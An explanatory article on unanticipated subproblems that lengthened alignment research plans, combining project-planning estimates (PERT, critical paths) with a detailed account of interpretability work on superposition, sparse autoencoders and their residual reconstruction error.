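# Unanticipated subproblems that lengthened alignment research roadmaps

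## What counts as an unanticipated subproblem

Alignment researchers look for ways to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of their work follows agendas, in which a group picks a goal, such as inferring a system's reasoning from its internal workings, and lists the steps it expects to take. Several groups found partway through that they first had to solve a problem they had left off the list or treated as a detail.

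A research roadmap is a list of the steps researchers expect to take towards their goal. They don't always publish the list, so a reader sometimes has to reconstruct it from their papers. Engineers used such lists long before alignment researchers did. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958), which set out a planning method for the Polaris submarine missile, defines a plan as "an ordered sequence of events (or activities) necessary to achieve a stated objective". The *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, calls a schedule a road map, and the first practice it lists is capturing every activity the work requires.

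Alignment plans are usually much looser than that. John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) is one of the few published as a numbered list. Step 1 is to clear up the field's confusions about agency, or what makes something an agent with goals and a picture of the world. Step 2 is to build an AI that correctly learns human values. Step 3 is an ellipsis, and step 4 is a joke about profit. Wentworth gave rough durations. He guessed that assembling a solution from whatever understanding was available would take under 12 months, but he allowed 18 to 24, and he expected the field to need about five years to have a general roadmap at all. He also wrote that nobody yet knew how to break the problem into subproblems, whereas engineers who launch satellites know what theirs are.

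An unanticipated subproblem is a step that researchers found necessary after work began, and that their roadmap either left out or treated as minor. Such a step may still have been foreseeable. In *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Tyson Browning and Ranga Ramasesh distinguish known unknowns, which planners know they do not know, from unknown unknowns, and argue that many unknown unknowns are things no one had bothered to find out. Kim's *Characterizing unknown unknowns* (2012) likewise concludes that many risks planners failed to identify were identifiable. Wentworth's ellipsis is a known unknown, so he could hardly call an obstacle that turned up there a surprise.

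### Four things that look alike

Suppose a team plans to publish an index to an old library by photographing the title pages, transcribing them and printing the result. Halfway through, the team finds that a third of the books are in a script none of its members can read. The plan is missing a step, because someone must decipher the script before transcription can continue.

A step is slow if the plan listed it but underestimated how long it would take, as when every title is legible but transcription takes two years instead of one. An underrated step falls between a slow step and an unanticipated subproblem. For example, the plan might mention restoring a few damaged pages, with no time set aside and nobody assigned, and the damage turns out to run through half the collection. The team knew of the difficulty but misjudged how much depended on it. The work can also grow because the goal changes,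 as when the library's patron decides, after the photographs have been taken, that he wants the full texts and not just the titles.

Unanticipated subproblems are steps that were missing from the plan or underrated in it. Slow steps and changed goals don't count, although all four lead to complaints that the project is late. The Navy planners also treated changed goals separately, noting in their report that a change in objectives will ordinarily change the plan. Such a change doesn't mean the original list of steps was faulty.

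The line between missing and slow steps depends on the plan's own level of detail. A new difficulty counts as an unanticipated subproblem if researchers had to state it as a problem in its own right and work on it separately, with methods that the listed step did not already include. If the plan lists transcription, deciphering an unknown script counts, but coping with bad handwriting does not, even if it makes transcription take two years. Without this limit, any slow step could be redescribed as one that contained missing steps, and every overrun would count as an unanticipated subproblem. Some cases will remain arguable.

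### How to tell in a real case

Three pieces of evidence help show whether an obstacle qualifies: what the researchers wrote in their plan at the time, when someone first described the obstacle publicly, and what work could not proceed until someone had dealt with it.

The wording of the plan matters because once an obstacle is well known, people remember having expected it, and an aside in an early paper starts to read like a warning. The date of the public statement is firmer evidence, but it shows only that the researchers knew of the problem by then. They may have discussed it among themselves for a year before writing it up, so the gap between the plan and the statement is an upper limit on how long the obstacle went unnoticed.

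Whether an obstacle lengthened the roadmap or was only interesting depends on what work it blocked. In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks, and it sets the earliest date the project can end. A task off that path has some slack, which is how long it can slip without moving the end date. A new three-month step on the critical path delays the project by three months, while the same step on a branch with six months of slack adds work but no delay.

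This is hard to apply to alignment research because many agendas never published a dated plan. Often the only evidence is the order of the papers. If a group writes that it will do X next, and two years later publishes on Y because X turned out to need Y, it is fair to infer a detour but not its length in months. The researchers may have spent part of the interval on something else, or taken up Y because it interested them and found the justification afterwards. For such agendas, "delay" means that another step came before the planned one, and the length of the delay can seldom be estimated.

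Four of the seven candidate episodes come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. Researchers found that they needed a new method to separate out what a system represents, that this method left part of the system's activity unexplained, that the units it produced might not be the right ones, and that even good units did not show how the system computes its answers. The other three concern eliciting latent knowledge (training a model to report what it knows even where humans cannot check), debate (having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge) and safety evaluations, where researchers had to repair the tests before they could rely on the results.

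### Why the usual estimate misses such steps

An ordinary allowance for uncertainty may not cover a missing step. The best-known way of making that allowance is the Program Evaluation Research Task, or PERT, the Navy's method for Polaris. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) describes how planners lay out the programme as a network of events in order, and the responsible technical staff estimate the time between one event and the next. The Navy Special Projects Office acknowledged that research projects lack close precedents and that unpredictable results would force frequent changes in the programme's detail.

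For each task an engineer gives three durations: an optimistic one (*a*), the most likely one (*m*) and a pessimistic one (*b*). Two formulas turn these into a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically stray from the mean:

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

standard deviation = (*b* − *a*) / 6

The first formula puts the mean a third of the way from the most likely time to the midpoint between the extremes, because the Navy team believed that tasks more often take longer than their most likely time than shorter. The team admitted that it chose the underlying curve by intuition because it lacked data. The second formula is a rule of thumb for distributions with a single peak.

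Suppose a project has five independent tasks done in series, each estimated at 2 months at best, 4 most likely and 12 at worst. Each task has a mean of (2 + 16 + 12) / 6 = 5 months and a standard deviation of (12 − 2) / 6, or about 1.67 months. The means add up to 25 months for the project. For independent tasks the squares of the standard deviations also add, so the project's standard deviation is 1.67 × √5, or about 3.7 months. If the total follows a normal curve, as the Navy team assumed for sums of this kind, the project has about a two in three chance of taking between about 21 and 29 months.

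Suppose the five tasks go exactly as expected, but the team discovers that it also needs a sixth step of 12 months. The project then finishes at 37 months, 3.2 standard deviations beyond the mean. On the normal curve, the chance of finishing that late is about 1 in 1,600. The true chance is somewhat higher because the individual estimates are lopsided, but it is still well under one per cent. The estimates were sound, but the formulas have no term for a task that is not on the list. Had the planner known of the sixth step and entered it at 8, 12 and 16 months, the same formulas would have given a mean of 37 months and a standard deviation of about 4, and the project would have finished on its expected date.

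We also can't tell from the finish date alone whether a roadmap missed a subproblem. Five listed tasks would also take 37 months with nothing missing from the list if they ran slowly and averaged 7.4 months each, which is well inside their stated range.

The pessimistic figure can partly allow for unanticipated steps. If the engineers in the example had given a pessimistic figure of 15 months instead of 12 for every task, a finish at 37 months would fall just within two standard deviations. The Navy's instructions recognise that an engineer may know from experience that unforeseeable developments cause most delays, and may set the figure by intuition. But they also tell the engineer to leave out "acts of God", which include the failure of a research project that all the experts expected to succeed. The estimate should include time for a failure and a fresh start only where expert opinion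 is divided. The instructions therefore provide for doubts that experts already have, but padding would cover a step that nobody has thought of only by luck.

An incomplete list also leads managers to watch the wrong tasks, because, as GAO warns, scheduling software will report an invalid critical path unless the schedule represents the entire scope of the work. The problem is not limited to large programmes. In a 2012 thesis at the University of Waterloo, Ester Moher traced part of the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things will take, to an incomplete idea of the steps involved. The habit persists even in tasks that people know well. Somebody could still write a full list of the steps in a familiar task, but there may be nobody who could do so for research.

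### Networks, activations and features

The interpretability cases concern neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers design a training process that adjusts the parameters over many examples until the outputs improve, rather than writing the network's rules themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that result, and in almost all cases they do not.

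The function works in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and the activation is the whole list a layer produces for a given input. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input. In a language model, the input is text in numerical form, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment.

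A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as being in French. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. In a layer with only two neurons, the direction for French might be (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly the feature is present, researchers multiply the matching entries of the activation and the direction, then add the results. An activation of (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so French is strongly present. An activation of (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so French is absent. The first neuron alone would be misleading, because its activation is higher for the text that is not French. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.

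Mechanistic interpretability aims to work out the algorithm a network has learned, and guessing is unreliable. One small network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, by using Fourier transforms, a technique based on waves, rather than carrying as a person would. Sharkey and colleagues describe a general procedure in which researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. If a description fails the check, they go back and improve either the description or the decomposition. This roadmap plans for repeated steps, but Sharkey and colleagues wrote it after years of work on the problem, so it is poor evidence of what earlier researchers expected.

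Many of those researchers began with the obvious decomposition, one neuron at a time, which followed the old neuroscience doctrine that the single neuron is the unit of function. They found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated features, so no single description fits it. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 1981 that a network's representations need not line up with individual neurons, but it was a long time before anyone made this idea a step in a research plan. Interpretability researchers came to favour superposition as the explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This turned the first step of the procedure into a research problem of its own.

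## Superposition made dictionary learning a required step

The attempt to read networks one neuron at a time became a research plan in March 2020, called the circuits programme. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying networks one small part at a time, as early microscopists studied living tissue. They based the programme on three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations. The second is that weights, the parameters that set how strongly one neuron influences another, link features into circuits. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

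The order of work follows from the first two claims. Researchers first find out what the neurons in two neighbouring layers represent, then read from the weights how the network builds the later features from the earlier ones. The group hoped that, with enough effort, they could break statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about circuits small enough to test.

Early results were good. The group worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. They gathered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. In one test, they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of the original, and the replacement behaved much like it.

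### What the group knew in 2020

Other neurons were harder to interpret. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that the group generated to excite it most strongly showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the group could see no subtle property that these shared. Such neurons undermine the second step of the plan. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can examine them separately.

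Olah and colleagues also found the network mixing unrelated features in the same neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The group named this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still tell whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

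Olah and colleagues had foreseen the obstacle. They called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda" and suggested either trying to "unfold" a network into one with pure features or training networks that never become polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation to earlier work on vision models, including a 2013 study that found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

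The group nevertheless underrated the problem. After thousands of hours of looking at neurons, they believed the typical neuron was understandable, and the articles they promised next were close studies of particular features and surveys of the rest. They hoped for a remedy but proposed no method for it and did not include it in the sequence.

Olah and colleagues wrote that they took their examples from InceptionV1 "for now" and believed their claims held generally, so the plan's scope included language models. The goal therefore did not change when researchers turned from photographs to text, although the problem became severe only then.

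### Language models made it a blocker

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process it with ordinary neurons. By 2022, Olah and others at the AI company Anthropic had worked out how small transformers with only attention layers operate, by rewriting the mathematics so that it didn't refer to the intermediate activations. This method fails for MLP layers because each neuron applies a nonlinear function.

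*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) described the failure to understand MLP layers as "a major blocker to further progress" and found polysemanticity more severe in language models than in vision models. It came out on 27 June 2022, a little over 27 months after the circuits essay. Work on attention had continued in the meantime, but no one could fully explain a standard language model without finding out what its MLP layers represent.

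### How superposition works

Superposition was still a conjecture at this point. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that researchers favoured it mainly because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives. Eleven weeks later, on 14 September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it directly by training networks small enough to inspect completely.

The input *x* to these networks is a list of *n* invented features. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, then tries to restore it:

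*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W*, a table of weights, is one feature's direction in the smaller space. *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the network recovers each feature along the same direction it used to store it. The bias *b* shifts each result, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, counting errors more heavily for features that the experimenters marked as important.

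Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the *m* most important features, no matter how sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when most features are active at once, but as the features become sparser, it begins to keep extra ones by giving them overlapping directions. Often it points two features in exactly opposite directions, so that they share one dimension.

When features overlap, the network's reading of one also picks up part of another, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. To see when overlap is still worthwhile, they sorted the inputs by how many features were active. In very sparse data, nearly every input with any active features has only one. If the other features' directions point partly away from the active one, the network's readings for those absent features are negative, and the ReLU turns them into zeros, so the interference causes no error. A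 slightly negative bias also removes small positive readings. Errors mostly arise when several features are active together, which is rare.

The switch to superposition is abrupt. In one experiment, the group gave a network two features and one hidden dimension, then varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. The network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both in superposition, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The group called this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting, and found the same boundaries when they calculated the loss of each arrangement directly.

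*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a version of this case by hand. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The network stores only their difference, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*).

| Features present | Probability | *h* | First read as | Second read as |
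|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | *p*² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder errs only in the last row, where it misses both features. For each feature the expected squared error is therefore *p*², while the feature's variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The usual measure of accuracy, *R*², is the share of the variance that the decoder accounts for:

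*R*² = 1 − *p*² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = 1 − *p* / (1 − *p*)

This is 0.89 when each feature appears 10% of the time and 0.99 when each appears 1% of the time, and it approaches 1 as features get rarer.

A linear decoder, which can only multiply *h* by one constant and add another, does much worse. Its best estimate of the first feature is *h*/2 + *p*. If *p* is 0.01, the estimate is 0.51 when only the first feature is present (the correct value is 1) and −0.49 when only the second is (the correct value is 0). Its *R*² is 1/2 at every value of *p*, because half the variance in *h* comes from the other feature.

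Storing both features in the network's one number still reduces the total expected error. If the network used the number for the first feature alone, and the decoder always read the second as absent, the error would be *p*. Storing both gives an error of 2*p*². At *p* = 0.01, that is 0.0002 instead of 0.01, fifty times less.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a feature may be present even when a linear test for it scores poorly. They also distinguish superposition from polysemanticity. Suppose two features lie along two neurons, at right angles, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back would separate the features. If language models had only this problem, researchers would just need to find the right axes. In superposition there are more features than axes, so no rotation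 can give each feature its own axis.

### Changing the network

Elhage and colleagues showed with toy networks that superposition can arise in training, but they said it was unclear how much of this carried over to real networks. Assuming it did, they listed three ways forward. Researchers could train models without superposition, search an ordinary model after training for an overcomplete set of directions (more directions than the layer has dimensions), or combine the two by changing the model just enough to make the search easier. They thought all three were possible if the model's performance didn't matter, but very difficult for a modern large language model.

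Anthropic had already attempted the first in its work on softmax linear units (SoLU). An ordinary MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. SoLU instead multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, a share between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole layer and strongly favours the largest values. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) roughly unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). SoLU therefore shrinks features spread over many neurons while largely preserving those that sit in one.

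In blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35 to 60 per cent, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU alone also made a model perform like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a common operation that rescales a layer's output. But rescaling also enlarges the small, spread-out activations that SoLU has just shrunk. The researchers came to suspect that performance had recovered partly because LayerNorm had restored some superposition, which would make some features harder to find than before. They still thought SoLU was worthwhile because people could understand more of the neurons.

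In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron is active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

The group explains why using a model with one neuron that either fires or doesn't. Each input has one of four equally likely features, A to D, and each feature calls for a different next word. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word, averaged over the data. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give A's word a probability of 1 a quarter of the time, but must otherwise split the probability among three words, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits the probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore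 favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

Bricken and colleagues had expected models without superposition to be possible but to perform badly. After these experiments, they judged the approach unworkable for language models. A planner who had chosen it from the 2022 list would have planned for a weaker model and got one that was still unreadable. Researchers have since tried a different change, making most of a model's weights zero. Bricken and colleagues also explored combined approaches, but the model they went on to analyze was a standard transformer, so they relied on searching for directions after training.

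### Sparse autoencoders

That search is called dictionary learning, and mathematicians and neuroscientists studied it long before anyone applied it to language models. For a layer with 512 neurons, the researcher tries to recover the values of several thousand features from 512 numbers, which is possible only because few features are active at once.

A small example shows how sparsity helps. Shi and colleagues consider three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (2, 0) is twice the first direction, but it is also three times the first plus the second and the third. Infinitely many other combinations also produce it, because the three directions add up to zero. A researcher who assumes that few features are active will choose the first combination, which uses only one direction.

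Bricken and colleagues tried several established methods for finding such recipes, but these had trouble with overfitting. The group also worried that the methods were too powerful and might find features the model itself can't use, because exact recovery is a computationally hard problem that a network can't be solving internally. They chose a weaker tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which resembles an MLP layer and can be trained on very large datasets.

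An SAE works in two stages. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes the values of its latents, usually many more of them than there are neurons:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)

The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction *d*ᵢ per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value:

*x̂* = *b*_d + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

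loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the latent values, and the constant *λ* sets its weight. In the three-direction example, both recipes rebuild (2, 0) perfectly, but the latent values add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the other, so the first has the lower penalty. A simple encoder can find the first recipe. Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction gives 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making its latent values tiny and its directions long.

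Bricken and colleagues tested this on a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They called this kind of model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". One of its neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 most closely.

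The group trained the SAE on up to 8 billion activations because the latents seemed sharper and easier to interpret with more data. Some latents stopped responding to any input during training, so the group periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

The results support a fairly strong claim about a very small model. The group argued that the typical latent is interpretable, that several have specific causal effects on the model's output and match no single neuron, and that together they account for a meaningful part of what the MLP layer does. The SAE trains without information about these causal effects, so they are an independent check on its latents. However, the group searched for some time for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory, so much of the case rests on people inspecting latents and judging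 that they make sense.

### How the list of tasks changed

The toy-model paper quickly changed research priorities. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), published two months later, summarises discussions among its researchers and those at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research. It lists "Solving superposition" as its first research topic and reports that several organisations were working on the three approaches. In 2020, superposition had been a difficulty within the first step of the plan.

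Researchers prioritized solving superposition partly because a solution would let them list every feature in a network and then check, for example, that no feature breaks a given rule. Safety arguments of that kind depend on a solution because researchers can't make a claim about all of a model's features without finding them all. Work that needs to find only a few features can proceed without one.

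Conjecture also reported that researchers disagreed about how central and how tractable superposition was. Its own interpretability team thought the field had been blaming superposition for too much. The team warned that networks might represent some things in ways other than as directions, or might learn dense correlations that no list of human concepts could capture. Conjecture was summarizing conversations rather than polling researchers, so its account doesn't establish how common each view was, but in November 2022 some researchers already expected to find more missing steps.

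Sparse autoencoders then changed the list of problems again. Other researchers had taken up the method independently after reading the toy-model paper. One published list of open problems about superposition now opens with a note from its author saying that this work has substantially changed which problems matter. When Anthropic released its own results in October 2023, it said it now saw engineering, rather than science, as the next main obstacle.

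The toy-model paper came out 30 months after the circuits essay, and *Towards Monosemanticity* followed almost 13 months later, on 4 October 2023. Researchers therefore took nearly 43 months to achieve a usable version of the 2020 plan's first step in a language model, and that model had only one layer. This figure overstates the delay, because for much of that time the same people were studying vision models or attention, and for the first two years few of them treated superposition as urgent. Counting from June 2022, when Anthropic's researchers called MLP layers a blocker in print, gives a narrower estimate of a little over 15 months.

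The engineering went quickly. In May 2024, about seven months after the one-layer result, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs with up to about 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest dictionary was about 260 times the size of the largest from 2023, but even an SAE that large leaves a residual error, the part of each activation that its latents do not reconstruct.

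## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

For an activation *x*, the residual error is *x* − SAE(*x*), where SAE(*x*) is the reconstruction. Researchers knew about it from the start, since using few latents leaves some error. They expected it to shrink as dictionaries grew, and in late 2023 growing the dictionaries looked like an engineering problem. By mid-2024 there was evidence that the error might level off well above zero. Residual error was therefore an underrated step, visible in every training run but studied as a subject of its own only when adding latents no longer looked like a full fix.

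The reconstruction error matters most for safety arguments that depend on a complete list of a model's features, because any feature the SAE leaves in that error is missing from the list.

The usual measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖*x* − SAE(*x*)‖² / average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here *x̄* is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time. Suppose a layer with two neurons produces only the activations (3, 4) and (−3, −4), equally often. The average is (0, 0), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 25 from it. If the SAE returns (3, 3) and (−3, −3), each error has a squared length of 1, so the FVU is 1/25, or 0.04. Even an error this small can mislead. A feature with the direction (−0.8, 0.6) is absent from (3, 4), because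 their dot product is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, but its dot product with the reconstruction (3, 3) is −2.4 + 1.8 = −0.6.

### An error that stops shrinking

The evidence for a floor came from OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which measured how the error falls as dictionaries grow. The paper first circulated in June 2024, about eight months after Anthropic's one-layer result. The researchers trained SAEs of many sizes, up to 16 million latents, on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family. Their SAEs keep the *k* largest latents for each activation and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly instead of penalising large latent values.

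The error fell roughly as a power law, in which each doubling of the dictionary removes the same proportion of the remaining error. But the curves fitted substantially better when the group added a constant that does not shrink, which they had not expected to need. A constant makes sense in language modelling, because nobody can predict text perfectly. An SAE, however, only has to copy its input, and a large enough one could in principle do so without error. With unlimited latents, it could assign one to every possible direction and rebuild any activation from a single latent, although the resulting dictionary would have no structure and a researcher would learn nothing from it. The constant therefore describes how trained SAEs behave over the sizes that people have tried, rather than a strict limit on all possible SAEs.

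Gao and colleagues suggest that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, and that an SAE makes slow progress on the less structured ones. To test the extreme case, they trained SAEs on random noise with 768 dimensions, about the size of a GPT-2 small activation. Error fell with the number of latents raised to the power −0.04 on the noise, against about −0.26 on real activations. At those rates, a dictionary a thousand times larger would remove about 83% of the error on real activations but only 24% on the noise. The error from a noisy component would look almost flat over any range a laboratory could practically test, so it could be mistaken for a constant. The experiment shows that unstructured noise would bend the curve in the right way, but not that the activations contain any.

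The floor also depends on sparsity. In the group's joint fit for GPT-4, it is 0.267 × *k*^(−0.085), where *k* is the number of active latents. The floor is 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.17 with 256, so allowing eight times as many lowers it by only about a sixth. The law holds only while *k* is small compared with the size of the activation.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs that other researchers can download. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and SAEs with about 60 active latents, their fit is

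FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × *W*^(−0.317)

where *W* is the number of latents.

| Latents (*W*) | Part that shrinks | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.126 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 0.004 | 0.19 |

Halving the part that shrinks takes about nine times as many latents. Going from 16 thousand to a million latents reduces the unexplained share of the variance by about 0.09, and going from a million to a billion would reduce it by another 0.03. The last row and the constant 0.186 are both extrapolated far beyond any dictionary in the set, and nobody has measured the constant directly. If the curve bent again at 100 million latents, the change would not show up in these data.

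### What the leftover consists of

Engels and colleagues then asked whether the residual has any structure. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). They dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each passage because early positions are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of these to fit two linear models that take the activation as input, one predicting the residual's squared length and the other predicting the residual vector itself, and tested both on the remaining 97,000.

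Both worked better than the researchers had expected. Across all the SAEs, the activation predicted between 70 and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. For the error vector, it predicted between 15 and 72%, with lower values for wider and less sparse SAEs. The error vector figure is an unweighted average over the vector's coordinates, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of the total error is predictable. The result is still odd, because the SAE receives the activation as its input, yet a linear formula applied to the same input recovers much of what the SAE failed to reconstruct. There must be whole sets of directions that the SAE mostly fails to learn.

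Shortened reconstructions alone don't explain why a linear formula can predict SAE error. Reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% too short, which a linear formula could correct by stretching them. But if that were the full explanation, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

The linear prediction gives a way to split the residual. If *B* is the table of weights that best predicts the error, leaving out a constant term, then

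linear error = *Bx*

nonlinear error = *x* − SAE(*x*) − *Bx*

At the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew at a fixed sparsity, while the linear error shrank. At other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat, though there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. Engels and colleagues argue that the part of the linear error that disappears as SAEs grow consists of absent features, ordinary features too rare for a small SAE to have learned. Their fitted curve flattens above the level of the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even in a very wide SAE.

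In one layer-20 SAE with 16 thousand latents, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal, so each would account for about 0.155 of the activation's variance. If the nonlinear part stays at 0.155, it makes up about five sixths of the 0.186 floor, and persistent linear error makes up the rest.

The split could be just an artefact of the regression, so the group looked for other differences between the two parts. One test relies on the idea that a vector made of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should have a squared length that a linear formula can predict. For example, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) might each be either off or on, at strengths 2 and 3. The activation is then (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 3), and its squared length, which is 0, 4, 9 or 13, equals its dot product with (2, 3). Across 329 SAEs, a linear formula predicted the squared length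 of whole activations almost perfectly. It also did well on the linear error but notably worse on the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could learn.

In another test, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error. A language model then wrote explanations of the new latents and used them to predict when each would fire. It did about five percentage points worse on the latents from nonlinear error. Both gaps point the same way as the length test, but they are small, and neither new SAE explained even half of the variance in its target.

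The group also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately, which improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear error therefore carries information that the model uses.

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues suppose that the residual has three sources: absent features, a dense component that a few directions can't capture, and "introduced" error, which arises when the SAE misestimates the values of features it has already learned. They suspect that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. To test whether their method could separate these sources, they built artificial activations from SAE latents and added known amounts of noise, which the method's estimates tracked closely. But when they built the activations from random directions, the method failed even without noise. They think random directions imitate real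 activations poorly. That may well be right, but the three-way account then rests on data that resemble what SAEs already find.

If the nonlinear part comes from the SAE's errors, a better encoder should reduce it. The group kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search that chose each activation's latents step by step. This cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network did slightly better, predicting 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error.

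Training on narrower data seems to reduce the linearly predictable part of SAE error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On that text, the specialised SAEs left a smaller residual, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This fits the idea that much linear error consists of features that a general dictionary had no room for.

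### Are the errors unusually harmful?

How much an SAE's reconstruction error changes a model's predictions can depend on the error's direction as well as its size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the model's next-word probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, about two to four and a half times as much as the random moves did. Gurnee called the errors pathological. If he was right, lowering the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) might not make an SAE more faithful to the model.

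The objection to this comparison is that a random direction is too weak a baseline. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary mostly within 50 of them. A random direction puts on average 5% of its squared length into those 50, so most of the change falls in dimensions that may have little effect on the model. An SAE's errors are more likely to lie in the 50 dimensions where activations vary, and they would do more damage for that reason alone.

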